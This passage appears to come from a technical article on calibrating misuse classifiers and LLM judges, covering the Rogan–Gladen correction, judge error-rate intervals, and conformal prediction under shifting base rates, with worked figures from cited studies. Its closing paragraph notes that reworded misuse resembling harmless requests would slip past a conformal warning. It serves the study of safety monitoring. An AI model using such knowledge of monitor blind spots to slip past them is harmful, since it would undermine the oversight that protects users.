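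This method is poorly suited to safety labels. Wu and Griffin assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast, though they suggest that updating with a delay could handle forecasts further ahead. The same idea could work for yes/no labels by updating the slope and intercept of a Platt map. But delayed updates would correct for earlier users, and with 100 random labels a day at a base rate of 0.1%, the sample would include a harmful request only about once every ten days. Undiscovered misuse would also bias each update, as it biases a map fitted once.

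The network suggests a more promising approach, since disagreement among classifiers can also be measured without labels. A map that takes both the average and the disagreement as inputs could respond as soon as a new classifier changes the level of disagreement. It would have to learn from earlier labelled data how disagreement should affect its output.

### When only a rate matters

A developer may only want to know what share of a model's answers are correct, or how common misuse is. The Rogan–Gladen formula described earlier estimates this from the share a judge approves and the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) develops the formula for language-model judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of correct answers it approves, and its specificity q₀, the share of incorrect answers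 it rejects.

Their main argument for the formula is that it still works when the base rate changes. It assumes only that q₁ and q₀ stay the same, which is the assumption behind the odds correction, applied to verdicts instead of scores. A recalibration map requires the share of correct answers among those approved to stay the same.

They also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Its approximate variance is

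[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the share approved among n answers, θ is the corrected share, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers with human labels. Suppose q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7, and the judge approves 60% of a very large set. The corrected share is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%. With 100 labels of each kind, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Spending the same 200 labels on a random sample of answers, and ignoring the judge, would give a margin of 7 points.

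The judge is therefore worth using only if it meets an accuracy condition that Lee and colleagues derive. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. For a harm with a base rate of 0.1%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to exceed 99.9% if the labelled cases are a random sample.

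Correcting several models' scores with one set of error rates can be worse than not correcting them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well away from zero.

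The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is zero for a judge that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This quantity was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so using the same error rates for both models was wrong, and the division magnified the mistake. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide. Another method, which adjusts each model's human-labelled average using the judge's verdicts, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead. Lee and colleagues' formula can allow for a judge whose errors depend on something measurable, such as the length of an answer, but only if a team knows what to measure. Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model, and the difference between models, before trusting a comparison.

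### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a set of possible labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li applies it after recalibration. A labelled case's error score is one minus the probability the map gave to its true label. With 99 labelled cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest error score. For a new request, the set includes every label whose error score would be at or below the cutoff, so it can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither.

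If the new request is exchangeable with the 99 labelled cases, its error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This holds however badly calibrated the map is. But the 90% is an average over all requests, and when harms are rare, a system can reach it while missing every harmful request. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a system that always answers "harmless" is right 99.9% of the time.

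A team can instead choose a separate cutoff for each class, which guarantees 90% coverage among harmful requests and 90% among harmless ones. The guarantee still holds when the base rate changes, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Setting a 90% cutoff for the harmful class requires at least nine labelled harmful cases, and ten are barely enough to be useful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, instead use unlabelled data from the new setting to reweight the calibration cases, both for setting cutoffs and for calibrating probabilities.

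No method keeps the guarantee under every possible change. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss of coverage is at most an amount that depends on how much the joint distribution of the error scores changes when the new case is swapped with an old one. But a team usually can't calculate this limit, because estimating the change without knowing the distributions is impractical, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes. If the possible changes are few and known in advance, such as a list of model settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser show that using the largest cutoff found under any of them preserves the guarantee but makes the prediction sets larger.

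Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the cutoff after each outcome to keep long-run coverage near its target, but it needs a label after every prediction, which a misuse monitor rarely has. Conformal sets can give a warning without labels. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applied classifiers calibrated on one security dataset to another, and 96% to 100% of their sets were empty, when at most 10% should have been. A team that saw so many empty sets could stop using the map immediately. But the warning depends on new cases getting unusual scores, so reworded misuse that looks like an ordinary harmless request wouldn't trigger it.
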